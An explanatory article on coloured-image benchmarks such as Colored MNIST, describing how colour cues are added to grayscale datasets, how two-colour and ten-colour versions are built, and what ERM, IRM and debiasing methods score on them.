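# Coloured-image benchmarks built from grayscale datasets: construction, interpretation and limits as tests of reliance on spurious colour cues

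## Why researchers add colour to grayscale images

Machine-learning researchers make coloured-image benchmarks by adding colour to grayscale pictures, most often of handwritten digits. The colour predicts what the picture shows in the training images, but in the test images it no longer does, or it predicts the wrong answer. A model that has learned the shapes should do about equally well on both sets, while one that has learned the colours should do much worse on the test images. Researchers therefore use the fall in accuracy to measure how much the model relies on colour.

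The models are image classifiers, functions that take the pixel values of an image and return one label from a fixed list, such as "cow" or "7". An early one was the Perceptron, which the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt developed in 1957 and which sorted images of 20 by 20 pixels into two classes. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (Hardt and Recht, 2021) describes how the machine computed a weighted sum of the pixels and adjusted the weights whenever it misclassified an example. Today's neural networks have far more weights and compute a more complicated function, but they also learn by correction from labelled examples, which form the training set. The experimenter keeps back a separate collection of labelled images, the test set, to measure how well the finished classifier does on images it was not trained on.

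Ordinary training goes by the name of empirical risk minimization (ERM). Given n training images x₁, …, xₙ with labels y₁, …, yₙ, it looks for the classifier f that makes the average error as small as possible:

(1/n) · Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here ℓ is the loss, a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. Nothing in the sum depends on which part of the image the classifier uses, so the classifier can use any feature that lowers the average.

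### Spurious cues and distribution shift

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky et al., 2019) describes a thought experiment in which most photographs of cows show green pastures and most photographs of camels show deserts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90% of the cows stand on grass and 90% of the camels on sand. The rule "green means cow, beige means camel" is then right on 90% of the training photographs. It is also right on 90% of the test photographs if they come from the same source, as they usually do, because researchers commonly shuffle all the data and split it at random. The flaw shows only when the mix changes. In a collection where 10% of the cows stand on grass and 10% of the camels on sand, the same rule is right 10% of the time, although the animals look the same.

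A change of this kind between the training images and those a model is later used on is a distribution shift. The landscape is a spurious cue: a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not reliably elsewhere. ERM does not penalise a model for using such a cue. The survey *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) explains that a network trained by ERM tends to rely on the cue over the animal's shape if the cue is strongly correlated with the label and easier to learn.

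Researchers disagree somewhat about what makes a cue spurious. Ye and colleagues define a spurious cue as an attribute that does not predict the label and appears in more than one class. Steinmann, Divo and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, object that a cue can match the label perfectly and still be spurious. They argue that whether a cue is spurious depends on the task. Water behind a bird is spurious if the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds by their appearance, but relevant if the task is to identify the habitat. Steinmann and colleagues' definition suits coloured digits better, because in some versions every training image of a given digit has the same colour.

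In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) gave photographs of cows to a commercial recognition service. It labelled a cow in an Alpine pasture "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For a cow by the sea, its top five labels included "water", "beach" and "seashore" but no animal. These are single pictures, but they also measured the effect on photographs from 20 automatic wildlife cameras in the American Southwest. A classifier misidentified 19.06% of the animals at camera locations seen in training and 41.04% at new locations.

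The background probably does not explain the whole difference. When Beery and colleagues cropped the pictures to a box around the animal, which removes most of the scenery, the error still rose from 8.14% to 19.56% at new locations. A new location also changes the lighting and the distance and angle to the animal, and an experiment on existing photographs cannot easily separate these effects.

Tighter control is possible but laborious. In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) cut objects out of photographs from ImageNet, a large collection with 1,000 classes, and pasted them onto backgrounds that were more or less closely related to the object. The accuracy of all 35 models tested fell as the background became less related, by about 9 to 19 percentage points across the scale. Six representative models were also tested on backgrounds from which the object had been removed, and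 they still classified the missing object correctly 13.3% of the time on average, compared with 0.1% for random guessing. A wide range of models therefore still rely on background. But the experiment required an accurate outline of every object, software to fill the holes under human supervision, and a scale of relatedness averaged from ten trained classifiers. Several of those ten were also among the 35 models tested, so extra checks were needed to show that the overlap did not produce the result. Even with these controls, accuracy rose for a minority of backgrounds as the background became less related.

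### What a grayscale source makes possible

Grayscale digits avoid most of this problem. They have no colour, so any link between colour and label is one the experimenter has added. The task doesn't need colour either, since a 7 is still a 7 whatever its colour. *REPAIR* (Li and Vasconcelos, 2019) bases its coloured digits on the intuition that a sound way of recognising digits involves no colour processing. The experimenter also writes the rule that assigns the colours, and so knows the strength of the link and can set it anywhere from no correlation to a perfect one, whereas with images of cows someone has to estimate how often grass appears with the label.

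Li and Vasconcelos also give that strength a number. Write Y for the label and Z for the colour. Their measure of bias is

B = I(Z; Y) / H(Y)

where H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label before anyone looks at the image, and I(Z; Y), the mutual information, is the amount by which seeing the colour reduces that uncertainty. B is 0 when colour is no help and 1 when it settles the matter. Ten equally common digits with one fixed colour each give B = 1. Two equally common classes, with a colour that matches the class 90% of the time, give about 0.53. In practice Li and Vasconcelos estimate B by training a simple linear classifier on the colours alone.

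A second advantage is that the experimenter can show the same handwritten 7 in red, in green or in a colour that never occurred in training, and so make test sets that differ only in colour. Beery and colleagues could not vary location alone in this way, because they could not photograph the same coyote in the same pose at two locations.

Li and Vasconcelos trained LeNet-5, a small network of a type long used to recognise digits, on digits whose colour was linked to their class. Its accuracy was high on test digits that followed the same colour rule. On the original grayscale digits, accuracy fell as the colour link in the training data grew stronger, and for the strongest links it came close to 10%, the rate expected from guessing among ten digits. The first test alone would not have revealed the problem. More training data of the same kind would not have helped, since the new images would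 follow the same rule.

Some of that fall may have another cause. When the link was strongest, the network had seen only ten narrow bands of colour, so a plain white digit was itself unfamiliar. Li and Vasconcelos weakened the link by letting the colours of each class vary more, which also widened the range of colours in the training set, so their experiment does not separate the two effects.

### The source datasets

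Four grayscale collections matter most here. All of them consist of images of 28 by 28 pixels.

| Dataset | Content | Classes | Training images | Test images | Class sizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | handwritten digits | 10 | 60,000 | 10,000 | roughly equal |
| Fashion-MNIST | clothes, shoes and bags | 10 | 60,000 | 10,000 | equal |
| Kuzushiji-MNIST | cursive Japanese characters | 10 | 60,000 | 10,000 | equal |
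| Kuzushiji-49 | cursive Japanese characters | 49 | 232,365 | 38,547 | very uneven |

MNIST dates from 1998 and draws on NIST, an older American collection of handwriting. Its makers gave the training and test sets similar mixes of writers. The test set originally had 60,000 images, but 50,000 were later lost; *Cold Case* (2019) reconstructs them. The remaining 10,000 are usually enough for coloured versions, because the sampling error at 50% accuracy is about half a percentage point, while colour can lower accuracy by tens of points.

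MNIST is easy, and two of the later collections are explicit attempts to replace it with something harder in the same format. For *Fashion-MNIST*, Xiao, Rasul and Vollgraf (2017) took colour product photographs from the online shop Zalando, shrank them and converted them to grayscale. They left out white products, which hardly stood out from the pale background. A support vector machine, a standard method that predates deep learning, reached 97.3% accuracy on MNIST and 89.7% on Fashion-MNIST. The conversion to grayscale removed the hue of each garment but not how light or dark it was. If some kinds of garment tend to be darker than others, the images already contain a cue other than shape before anyone adds colour, which is a small flaw for a colour experiment.

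Kuzushiji is a cursive script that people in Japan used for over a thousand years. Schools stopped teaching it in the 1900s, and Ueki and Kojima (2020), in *Survey on Deep Learning-based Kuzushiji Recognition*, put the number of people in Japan who can read it now at a few thousand. Clanuwat, Bober-Irizar and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Learning for Classical Japanese Literature*, made the Kuzushiji-MNIST and Kuzushiji-49 datasets from scans of 35 books printed in the 18th century. Kuzushiji-MNIST has ten hiragana characters, one for each row of the traditional table of the syllabary. Kuzushiji-49 has 48 hiragana characters and a repetition mark. The datasets are hard because one character can have several quite different written forms, which descend from different Chinese characters, so a classifier has to learn to give the same label to shapes with little in common. The forms of the syllable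 "ka", for example, descend from twelve Chinese characters.

Kuzushiji-49 keeps the character frequencies of its source books, up to a cap of 7,000 images per class. In the 2018 count, many classes reach the cap, while the rarest, an obsolete character for "e", has 456 images. Six sevenths of each class go to training, which leaves about 65 test images for that character and 1,000 for a common one. Plain accuracy would therefore barely reflect performance on the rare classes, so Clanuwat and colleagues average the accuracies of the 49 classes, giving each equal weight. Their paper gives a total of 266,407 images, but the dataset's repository, ROIS-CODH's *Kuzushiji-MNIST* (2018), gives 270,912, the figure now in general use. In the repository, ROIS-CODH asks anyone who downloaded the data before 5 February 2019 to download it again because of faults in the image processing.

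Clanuwat and colleagues ran the same methods on MNIST and on their own two datasets:

| Method (2018 results) | MNIST | Kuzushiji-MNIST | Kuzushiji-49 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour (4 neighbours) | 97.14% | 91.56% | 86.01% |
| Small convolutional network | 99.06% | 95.12% | 89.25% |
| 18-layer ResNet | 99.56% | 97.82% | 96.64% |

The nearest-neighbour method compares a new image with the stored training images pixel by pixel and classifies it using the labels of the four most similar. It makes about five times as many errors on Kuzushiji-49 as on MNIST. For the ResNet, a much deeper network, the ratio is between seven and eight. On the corrected data, the repository now lists scores of 83.65% for nearest neighbour and 98.29% for the best method, so the gap between the best results on the two datasets has narrowed but not closed.

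When a network misclassifies a recoloured MNIST digit, the digit's shape is rarely the cause, because almost any network can learn MNIST shapes. On Kuzushiji-49, an error may come from the colour or from a difficult character. Distinguishing the two requires a grayscale result for the same network trained on the same amount of data.

In all four collections, the training and test images also resemble each other by design. This comes from the mix of writers in MNIST, random selection within each class in Fashion-MNIST, and the use of the same 35 books for both parts of the Kuzushiji sets. So if accuracy drops after colouring, the experimenter's colours are by far the most likely reason.

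### The first coloured digits

Researchers have used coloured digits for this purpose since at least December 2018. In *Learning Not to Learn*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2018) presented a method for making a network discard a known cue. They found that existing benchmarks could not test it because their makers had carefully matched the training and test data, so they "planted" a colour cue in images of digits. Each digit had its own typical colour in the training set, while the colours in the test set were random. They also trained on biased sets of photographs, such as bright dogs and dark cats, or faces in which age correlated with gender, but for these they could only select from existing pictures.

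In April 2019, Li and Vasconcelos raised a different concern. They were mainly interested in recognising actions in video, where a model may do well by looking at a single frame and ignoring the movement. They first used coloured digits, where they could set the strength of the unwanted cue, before turning to videos, where they could only suspect that one existed.

In July 2019 Arjovsky and colleagues reduced the task to two classes and two colours, and reversed the link between colour and class at test time so that a classifier relying on colour would do worse than chance. They also split the training data into two environments in which the link differed in strength. Their method, invariant risk minimization (IRM), needs that difference to identify the unstable cue.

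All three groups called their data Colored MNIST, and the name now covers datasets with different numbers of classes, colours and test sets, so scores on them are not comparable. The versions that keep all ten digits and tie a colour to each are best called ten-colour MNIST, and the version by Arjovsky and colleagues two-colour MNIST. Researchers still use both the name and the practice. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) lists coloured MNIST among four widely used benchmarks for spurious correlation, alongside datasets of birds, celebrity faces and online comments. Its experiments use a version with two classes, the digits 0 to 4 and the digits 5 to 9.

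## Building the two-colour, two-class test from MNIST

Two-colour MNIST is simple enough that its builder can work out on paper what each strategy should score, before training anything. Arjovsky and colleagues take every digit through four steps:

1. Give the image a preliminary label: 0 for the digits 0 to 4, and 1 for the digits 5 to 9.
2. Flip this label with probability 0.25. The result is the final label, which serves for both training and scoring.
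3. Copy the final label to a colour value, and flip the copy with probability e. In the first training environment e is 0.2, in the second it is 0.1, and in the test environment it is 0.9.
4. Draw the digit in red if the colour value is 1 and in green if it is 0.

The three environments differ only in e.

A handwritten 7 in the first training environment has a preliminary label of 1, which it keeps with probability 0.75. It is coloured red with probability 0.8 if it keeps that label, and green with probability 0.8 if the label flips to 0. About 65% of the sevens in this environment are therefore red (0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2), compared with 70% in the second environment and 30% at test. Colour is only loosely associated with the digit, but much more closely with the label, because it is assigned from the label after the noise is added.

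The released code keeps every second pixel in each direction, which shrinks the digits to 14 by 14 pixels. It then copies the gray image into a red channel and a green channel, and sets one of them to zero. There is no blue channel, so a network that expects three-channel images needs a different first layer. Each input has 392 numbers, at least half of them zero. The background stays black, so only the pen strokes have colour. A later version in PyWhy's *dowhy.causal_prediction.datasets package*, part of a software library for causal inference, has the same format, with an input shape of (2, 14, 14) and environments named +90%, +80% and −90%.

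The code shuffles the first 50,000 images of MNIST's training file and deals them alternately to the two training environments, 25,000 to each. The test environment consists of the last 10,000 images of the same file, not MNIST's official test set. The code numbers both the classes and the colours in the opposite order to the paper, so the two changes cancel.

### Why the labels are noisy and the colours reversed

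The label noise gives a quarter of the images a wrong label, in both training and test, and so puts a perfect score out of reach. It also makes colour a better predictor than shape in training, where colour is right 85% of the time on average and shape only 75%. Without the noise, shape would determine the label, and a network that reduced its training error as far as possible would have to use shape. Arjovsky and colleagues added the noise deliberately, so that any method that only minimizes training error will tend to use colour. ERM is not malfunctioning when it follows colour, because that is the correct solution to the training problem.

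The recipe assigns colour after flipping the labels, and this order matters as much as the noise. Because colour follows the flipped label, it carries information about the flips that shape does not. If a builder instead coloured the digits by the preliminary label and flipped the labels afterwards, colour would match the final label only 67.5% of the time (0.85 × 0.75 + 0.15 × 0.25) and would add nothing to what shape already indicates.

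In a single training set, shape and colour would both be imperfect predictors, and the data would not show that one of them was unstable. IRM can detect this from two training environments because shape predicts the label correctly 75% of the time in both, while colour does so 80% of the time in one and 90% in the other. ERM pools the images and so cannot use this difference, whereas IRM penalizes predictors whose best final scaling differs between environments. A single training set with e = 0.15 has the same mix of images and is enough to test whether an ordinary network follows colour.

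Everything else stays the same across environments, including the mix of digits and the frequency of the two labels, which makes the task easier. Arjovsky and colleagues note that methods that match the distribution of features within each class across environments could in principle do as well here as IRM, although they would fail if the mix of digits changed. Success on two-colour MNIST therefore does not distinguish between the two approaches.

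Reversing the colours at test distinguishes a network that follows colour from one that has learned nothing, whereas both would score 50% if the test colours were random. The reversal is simple with only two classes, because two colours can be swapped in only one way.

### Working out the scores

The label flip and the colour flip are independent, so multiplying their probabilities gives the expected number of images of each kind. The training column pools the two environments.

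| Per 1,000 images | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Shape and colour both match the label | 637.5 | 75 |
| Only colour matches | 212.5 | 25 |
| Only shape matches | 112.5 | 675 |
| Neither matches | 37.5 | 225 |
| **Correct answers from following colour** | **850** | **100** |
| **Correct answers from following shape** | **750** | **750** |

Following colour and following shape give the same answer whenever the two cues agree, even if both are wrong, so only images where they disagree can distinguish the two strategies. In training, the cues disagree on 325 of every 1,000 images, and colour indicates the correct label in about 65% of these. At test, they disagree on 700 of every 1,000, and colour indicates the correct label in fewer than 4% of these.

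Likelihood ratios show why a good predictor should not compromise between the cues. A likelihood ratio is the number of times more probable an observation is under one label than under the other. In the pooled training data, the colour red multiplies the odds in favour of label 1 by 0.85/0.15, or about 5.7. A digit from 5 to 9 multiplies them by 0.75/0.25, which is 3. If the two labels are equally common, as they nearly are, a red 7 has odds of 17 to 1 in favour of label 1, a probability of 94%. For a green 7 the odds are

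(0.75/0.25) × (0.15/0.85) ≈ 0.53

which is a probability of 35%. The best guess for the green 7 is therefore label 0, the answer that colour suggests. Shape changes how confident the best predictor is but never changes its answer, because 3 is smaller than 5.7. The best predictor in training is thus right 85% of the time there and 10% of the time at test.

Pooling the training environments does not cause the reliance on colour. In *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?*, Ahuja, Wang and colleagues (2020) calculated how often the label matches the shape when shape and colour suggest different labels. It does so in 25% of these cases in the training environment with e = 0.1, 43% in the one with e = 0.2 and 96% at test. Both training figures are below 50%, so even a separate network for each environment would do best to follow colour.

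Colour predicts the label better than shape does when the colour's flip probability is lower than the label's. Reducing the label noise from 25% to 15% makes the two cues equally predictive in the pooled data, and below 15% the best predictor uses shape. A network might still use colour because it is easier to learn, but the benchmark would then test instead whether the network uses an easier cue over a more predictive one.

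### The shape-only ceiling

A model that recognises every digit and ignores colour is right 75% of the time in all three environments. *When can we formulate the Out-of-Distribution Generalization problem as an invariance problem?* (Koyama and Yamaguchi, 2020) gives this shape-only ceiling in general form as max(p, 1 − p), where p is the probability of flipping the label. A score of 70% on two-colour MNIST is therefore close to the best that shape allows, and does not mean that the model misjudged 30% of the digits.

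A model can score above 75% on the test images by using colour. One that reads green as label 1 and red as label 0 scores 90% there, because colour still predicts the label but in the opposite direction from training. The same model scores 15% on the training images. A method that ends up partly relying on this reversed rule can therefore gain test accuracy without recognising digits any better, and a test score above the training score is the sign of this.

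*Fishr* (Ramé, Dancette and Cord, 2022) proposes a training method that makes the variance of the gradients, the signals by which a network adjusts its weights, similar across environments. When they applied it to all layers except the last, accuracy was 65.6% in training, 70.0% on gray test digits and 73.8% on test digits with reversed colours. A network that used only shape should score about the same on all three. This one probably used colour to some extent in the reversed direction, so its 73.8% overstates how well it recognises shapes.

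The ceiling also assumes that no colour has a stable relationship to the label. Koyama and Yamaguchi built an extended version in which one does, by adding a blue channel that is either on or off. They flip the label with probability 0.25 when blue is off and 0.75 when it is on, so a blue component means that the label is usually the opposite of what the shape suggests. This holds in every environment, while the link between red or green and the label varies as before. A model that ignores all colour and uses only shape scores 25% in the worst environment, whereas one that combines shape with the blue channel can reach 75%.

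### What networks actually score

Arjovsky and colleagues trained small fully connected networks on these data, ten times for each method. For comparison, they also trained a network by ERM on gray digits. The released code recovers the original gray images by adding the red and green channels.

| | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Following colour (calculated) | 85% | 10% |
| ERM on coloured digits | 87.4% | 17.1% |
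| Following shape (calculated) | 75% | 75% |
| ERM on gray digits | 73.5% | 73.0% |

The gray network scores a little below 75% because it puts some digits in the wrong class. If it does this to a fraction d of all digits, its expected accuracy is 75% minus half of d. Each such error counts as a wrong answer when the label is right, but as a correct one when the noise has flipped the label. An accuracy of 73.0% corresponds to putting about 4% of the digits in the wrong class. The label noise halves the effect of these errors on accuracy, so two-colour MNIST is an insensitive measure of how well a network recognises shapes.

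ERM on coloured digits reaches 87.4% accuracy in training, which is more than the calculation seems to allow. No rule based on shape and colour can be right more than 85% of the time except by luck, and with 50,000 images luck adds only a few tenths of a point. The network probably memorized part of the training set. To score that high, it must have learned the labels of at least 1,200 individual images that go against the colour rule. The flips are random, so memorizing these labels doesn't help on new images. The gray network did not exceed its 75% limit, either because it memorized less or because its shape errors offset the gain from memorization.

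The test score of 17.1% is also higher than the 10% expected from colour alone. If the network follows shape in a fraction q of the images where shape and colour disagree, the table of 1,000 test images gives an accuracy of 10% + 65% × q, so q is about 11%. Some of this may be a side effect of memorization, because a network that has learned a particular red 2 as an exception to the colour rule may treat similar red 2s the same way.

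Other groups got similar results for ERM. Ramé and colleagues, who kept strictly to the original implementation, report 86.4% accuracy in training and 14.0% at test. Koyama and Yamaguchi report 17.2% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 2.9 points, in the worst environment, which for ERM is the reversed one.

When Ramé and colleagues tested their ERM networks on gray digits, accuracy rose from 14.0% to 71.0%. The networks had therefore learned the shapes nearly as well as the ceiling allows, but colour outweighed shape whenever both were present. A score near 10% is good evidence that a network follows colour, but it is not evidence that the network cannot recognise digits.

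### Tying colour to the label in other ways

In the original recipe, the builder fixes the label first and then chooses the colour based on it, so colour is an effect of the label. Ahuja and colleagues call this the anti-causal version because the network predicts a cause from its effect. They point out that many real datasets may have no such cue, for instance when people label images by looking at them. They therefore built versions in which confounding or selection links colour to the label, and trained networks on each with ERM and IRM.

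In the confounded version, a hidden factor, the label flip, influences both the label and the colour. The colour value (0 for red, 1 for green) starts as a copy of the flip, 1 if the label was flipped and 0 if not, and is then inverted with probability 0.1, 0.2 or 0.9, depending on the environment. Ahuja and colleagues calculate that the share of red among images with label 1 is 70% and 65% in the two training environments and 30% at test. The same calculation gives identical shares for label 0, so colour alone does not help predict the label within any one environment.

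Colour becomes useful only together with shape. In training, a green digit has a flipped label with a probability of 75% in one environment and 57% in the other. The best rule is therefore to give the answer the shape suggests for red digits and the opposite answer for green ones. This rule is right 85% of the time in training and 10% at test, the same as the colour rule in the original version. Measuring how well colour alone predicts the label would not reveal this reliance on colour. The bias measure B of Li and Vasconcelos, for example, would be close to 0.

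Ahuja and colleagues instead use selection. They give each digit a random colour, then keep or discard the image depending on whether the colour matches the class. They keep matching images with probability 0.9 in the first training environment, 0.8 in the second and 0.1 at test, and the others with probability 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9. On average this discards half the images. Among those kept, colour matches the label 90%, 80% and 10% of the time, as in the original version, but there is no label noise. Shape fully determines the label, so the correct answer for any given image is the same in all three environments. This is covariate shift, in which the mix of images changes but the relation between image and label does not.

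Ahuja and colleagues report test errors, averaged over ten runs. Converted to accuracy, they are as follows:

| How colour is linked to the label | Method | 1,000 training images | 10,000 | 60,000 | Shape-only ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect (original) | ERM | 22.0% | 25.3% | 28.0% | 75% |
| | IRM | 22.9% | 39.6% | 67.2% | |
| Confounding | ERM | 34.8% | 33.1% | 32.4% | 75% |
| | IRM | 34.4% | 40.7% | 55.1% | |
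| Selection | ERM | 52.7% | 84.2% | 91.9% | 100% |
| | IRM | 57.2% | 85.2% | 90.4% | |

When colour is an effect of the label, sixty times as much data raises the accuracy of ERM by only six points. This is expected from the arithmetic, because the best predictor on the training data follows colour however many images there are. IRM gains 44 points from the same increase, but with 1,000 images it is hardly better than ERM. The 28.0% for ERM is well above the 17.1% that Arjovsky and colleagues measured. Memorization may again be the reason, since Ahuja and colleagues ran ERM for 100 passes through the training data to make sure that it had finished learning.

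Under confounding, ERM is right about a third of the time, however much data it is trained on. A network that had fully learned the best training rule would score 10%, so the networks have probably learned the rule only in part. That would not be surprising, because the rule reverses the meaning of a shape depending on its colour, which is harder to learn than reading the colour alone. IRM reaches 55.1%, which Ahuja and colleagues describe as only marginally better than guessing. They suggest that cues due to confounding are harder to remove and may require more data. In a mixed version, where colour follows the label for 80% of the images and the flip for the rest, IRM reaches 67.2% with 60,000 images, against 40.3% for ERM.

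With selection, neither method has a clear advantage. IRM does better with 1,000 and 10,000 images, and ERM does better with 5,000, 30,000 and 60,000. Ahuja and colleagues explain this by proving that under covariate shift both methods approach the same predictor and need similar amounts of data. For effects and confounding, they prove that ERM stays biased even with unlimited data, while IRM comes close to the right predictor. Those proofs concern linear and polynomial models, and for polynomials the required number of environments grows quickly with the number of input variables. The results of the digit experiments agree with the theory, but the proofs do not cover them because the experiments use a neural network and two environments.

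Even under selection, colour influences ERM at first. Its accuracy after 1,000 images is only 52.7%, although shape alone could solve the task perfectly, almost certainly because of the reversed colours. Colour probably still has some influence after 60,000 images, when the error is about 8%. The simple nearest-neighbour method misclassifies fewer than 3% of ordinary MNIST digits, even though it has to choose between ten classes instead of two.

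The selection version differs from the others in the source of the link and in having no label noise. In principle only the source matters. If a builder flipped a quarter of the labels after selecting the images, shape would still be the best predictor, with a maximum accuracy of 75%, because colour would carry no information about the flips. Ahuja and colleagues did not run this version, which would show whether ERM still learns to rely on shape when the labels are as noisy as in the original recipe.

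## Building versions with one colour per class

Ten-colour MNIST usually has no label noise, so a network that ignores colour can approach 100% accuracy instead of 75%. Colour predicts the label slightly less accurately than shape does in the training images, so a network that relies on colour does so because colour is easier to learn.

The builder assigns one colour to each of the ten digits and decides how closely the training images follow that assignment. An image in its digit's assigned colour is bias-aligned, and an image in any other colour is bias-conflicting. If all training images were bias-aligned, colour and shape would predict the labels equally well, and nothing in the data would favour shape. The difficulty of the test therefore depends largely on the bias-conflicting images.

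### Setting the strength of the link

Kim and colleagues blur the colours. For a training image of the digit y, they draw the colour

c = μ_y + ε, with ε ~ N(0, σ²)

where μ_y is the mean colour of that digit and ε is random noise. They use seven values of the variance σ², from 0.02 to 0.05. For a test image they pick one of the ten mean colours at random and add the same kind of noise. A larger variance makes the test easier, because the colours of different digits overlap more.

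The overlap also depends on the choice of colours. The mean colour for the digit 1 is teal, with RGB values (0, 128, 128), and the mean for the digit 3 is a bluer shade, (0, 149, 182). If the variance applies to each channel separately on a scale from 0 to 1, the standard deviation is 0.14 at the smallest variance, while the two means are only 0.23 apart. Even the best rule based on colour would then confuse ones and threes about 21% of the time, and about 31% of the time at the largest variance. Anyone using this recipe should check the distances between all 45 pairs of colours.

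Bahng, Chun and colleagues (2019), in *Learning De-biased Representations with Biased Representations*, set a probability instead. They leave the digits white and colour the background. An image of the digit y gets that digit's colour b(y) with probability ρ, and otherwise one of the nine other colours. If those nine are equally likely,

P(colour = b(y) | y) = ρ

P(colour = k | y) = (1 − ρ)/9 for each other colour k

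The four training sets have ρ between 0.99 and 0.999, where ρ is the probability that a digit appears in the colour assigned to its class. The unbiased test set uses ρ = 0.1, which makes all ten colours equally likely for every digit, so colour gives no information about the digit. At ρ = 0 it would still give some, because each colour would rule out one digit.

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Debiased Representation via Disentangled Feature Augmentation*, colour the strokes and fix the share of conflicting images at 0.5%, 1%, 2% or 5%. For a training set of 60,000 images, a share of 0.5% means

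0.005 × 60,000 = 300 conflicting images

and 59,700 aligned ones. That is 30 conflicting images per digit, or about three for each digit in each of its nine unusual colours. Setting ρ = 0.995 gives the same number on average, but the actual count varies from one dataset to the next with a standard deviation of about 17. At ρ = 0.999 only about 60 images conflict. Since there are 90 unusual combinations of digit and colour, many of them never occur in training.

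The stated share is not always the actual one. Lee and colleagues train on 55,000 images and list the exact counts:

| Stated share | Conflicting images | Actual share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 249 | 0.45% |
| 1% | 491 | 0.89% |
| 2% | 986 | 1.79% |
| 5% | 2,449 | 4.45% |

Each actual share of conflicting images is about nine tenths of the stated one, probably because the program picks the stated share of images and gives each a random colour from all ten, so about one in ten gets its usual colour back. A builder who draws only from the nine other colours will get about 11% more conflicting images and a slightly easier test.

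### Accuracy under ordinary training

Several groups have measured how ordinary training (ERM) responds as the link tightens. Chakraborty and Das (2021), in *RC2020 Report*, reran the experiments of Bahng and colleagues with the original code and added weaker links. Li, Hoogs and Xu (2022), in *Discover and Mitigate Unknown Biases with Debiasing Alternate Networks*, trained one kind of network on both stroke-coloured and background-coloured digits. They report accuracy separately for aligned and conflicting images, which can be converted to accuracy on randomly coloured digits:

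accuracy = 0.1 × (accuracy on aligned images) + 0.9 × (accuracy on conflicting images)

The table gives all results on this scale, on which a network that follows only colour scores 10%. The shares are the stated ones.

| Conflicting share | Stroke, Lee and colleagues | Stroke, Li and colleagues | Background, Li and colleagues | Background, Bahng and colleagues | Background, Chakraborty and Das |
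|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | – | – | – | 10.4% | 10.2% |
| 0.3% | – | – | – | 33.4% | 48.6% |
| 0.5% | 35.2% | 17.1% | 11.8% | 72.1% | 73.0% |
| 1% | 52.1% | 26.9% | 14.9% | 89.1% | 88.1% |
| 2% | 65.9% | 45.3% | 29.7% | – | 93.6% |
| 5% | 82.2% | 73.9% | 59.6% | – | 96.9% |

In the experiments of Bahng and colleagues, accuracy falls from 89.1% to 10.4% as the conflicting share drops from 1% to 0.1%. On test images that followed the training rule, the same networks scored 100% throughout. The bias measure B of Li and Vasconcelos hardly registers the change. For ten equally common digits it is

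B = 1 − [h(ρ) + (1 − ρ) log₂ 9] / log₂ 10

where h(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ). This gives 0.966 at ρ = 0.99 and 0.996 at ρ = 0.999. Near its upper end, B is therefore a poor guide to difficulty, and the number of conflicting images is more informative.

Results are least stable at the values of ρ where accuracy is partway through its fall. At ρ = 0.997, Bahng and colleagues report a standard error of 12.1 points over three runs. Chakraborty and Das describe their results as within 1% of the originals, but their accuracy for ordinary training at this setting is 15 points higher. With such a large standard error, the gap could easily be due to chance. Comparing training methods in this range requires many more than three runs.

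The test becomes too easy when the share of conflicting images is high. Chakraborty and Das measured an accuracy of 98.1% for ordinary training when 10% of the images conflicted and 98.4% at 15%. With so many conflicting images, this network learns the shapes under ordinary training, which leaves little for a special method to improve. From a share of 1% upward, ordinary training even did better, by less than half a point, than ReBias, the training method that Bahng and colleagues had designed the dataset to test.

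Lee and colleagues also compared the effect of adding more distinct conflicting images with that of showing the same ones more often. They trained on batches of 256 images and drew the conflicting ones from either their 1% or their 5% dataset. With the smaller pool, raising the conflicting share of each batch from 1% to 50% increased accuracy from 49.9% to 67.2%. Keeping the share at 1% but drawing from the larger pool increased it to 78.0%. Variety thus helped more than repetition, probably because a network can memorize a few hundred images without learning what the digits have in common. The same percentage therefore gives a harder test on a smaller training set, which contains fewer conflicting images.

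Difficulty can also vary at the same percentage. At a share of 0.5%, the results in the table range from 11.8% to 73.0%, with both extremes coming from coloured backgrounds. Bahng and colleagues used a convolutional network with large filters, while Li and colleagues used a fully connected one, so the choice of network may account for much of the gap.

### Colouring the stroke or the background

Let g be the gray value of a pixel in the original image, from 0 for background to 1 for full stroke, and let c be the assigned colour. The two ways of colouring can be written as

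stroke: x = g · c

background: x = g · white + (1 − g) · c

In the stroke version, the grayscale pixel values are multiplied by the colour, so only the pixels that form the digit show it, and their position changes from image to image. The colour also affects how strongly the shape appears in each channel. A pure red digit is missing from the green and blue channels, so a network that has learned to find strokes in the green channel will not find them there.

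In the background version, colour and shape are largely in different places. A corner pixel almost always shows the pure colour and carries no information about the digit's shape, while a white stroke has the same pixel values whatever the colour around it. The coloured area is also much larger than when the strokes are coloured, since the strokes of an MNIST digit cover only about a fifth of the image. Separating colour from shape could in principle help a network learn either cue.

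In Li and colleagues' experiments, colouring the background favoured reliance on colour. Their fully connected network did worse on conflicting images with coloured backgrounds at every share they tried, probably because such a network can read the colour from any fixed corner pixel. But their comparison changes both the coloured area and the entanglement, so it does not show which matters.

The choice can also change which training method looks best. Li and colleagues compared their method, DebiAN, with several others, including PGI. PGI uses a small network to sort the training images into groups, then penalizes the classifier if its predictions differ between groups. Neither method is given colour labels. The table shows accuracy on conflicting images only, averaged over three runs.

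| Conflicting share | Ordinary training: stroke / background | PGI: stroke / background | DebiAN: stroke / background |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 7.9% / 2.0% | 27.0% / 10.0% | 24.8% / 20.9% |
| 1% | 18.7% / 5.4% | 41.9% / 12.9% | 43.3% / 42.6% |
| 2% | 39.2% / 21.8% | 57.5% / 18.1% | 55.5% / 53.4% |
| 5% | 71.0% / 55.1% | 70.6% / 33.9% | 73.0% / 70.7% |

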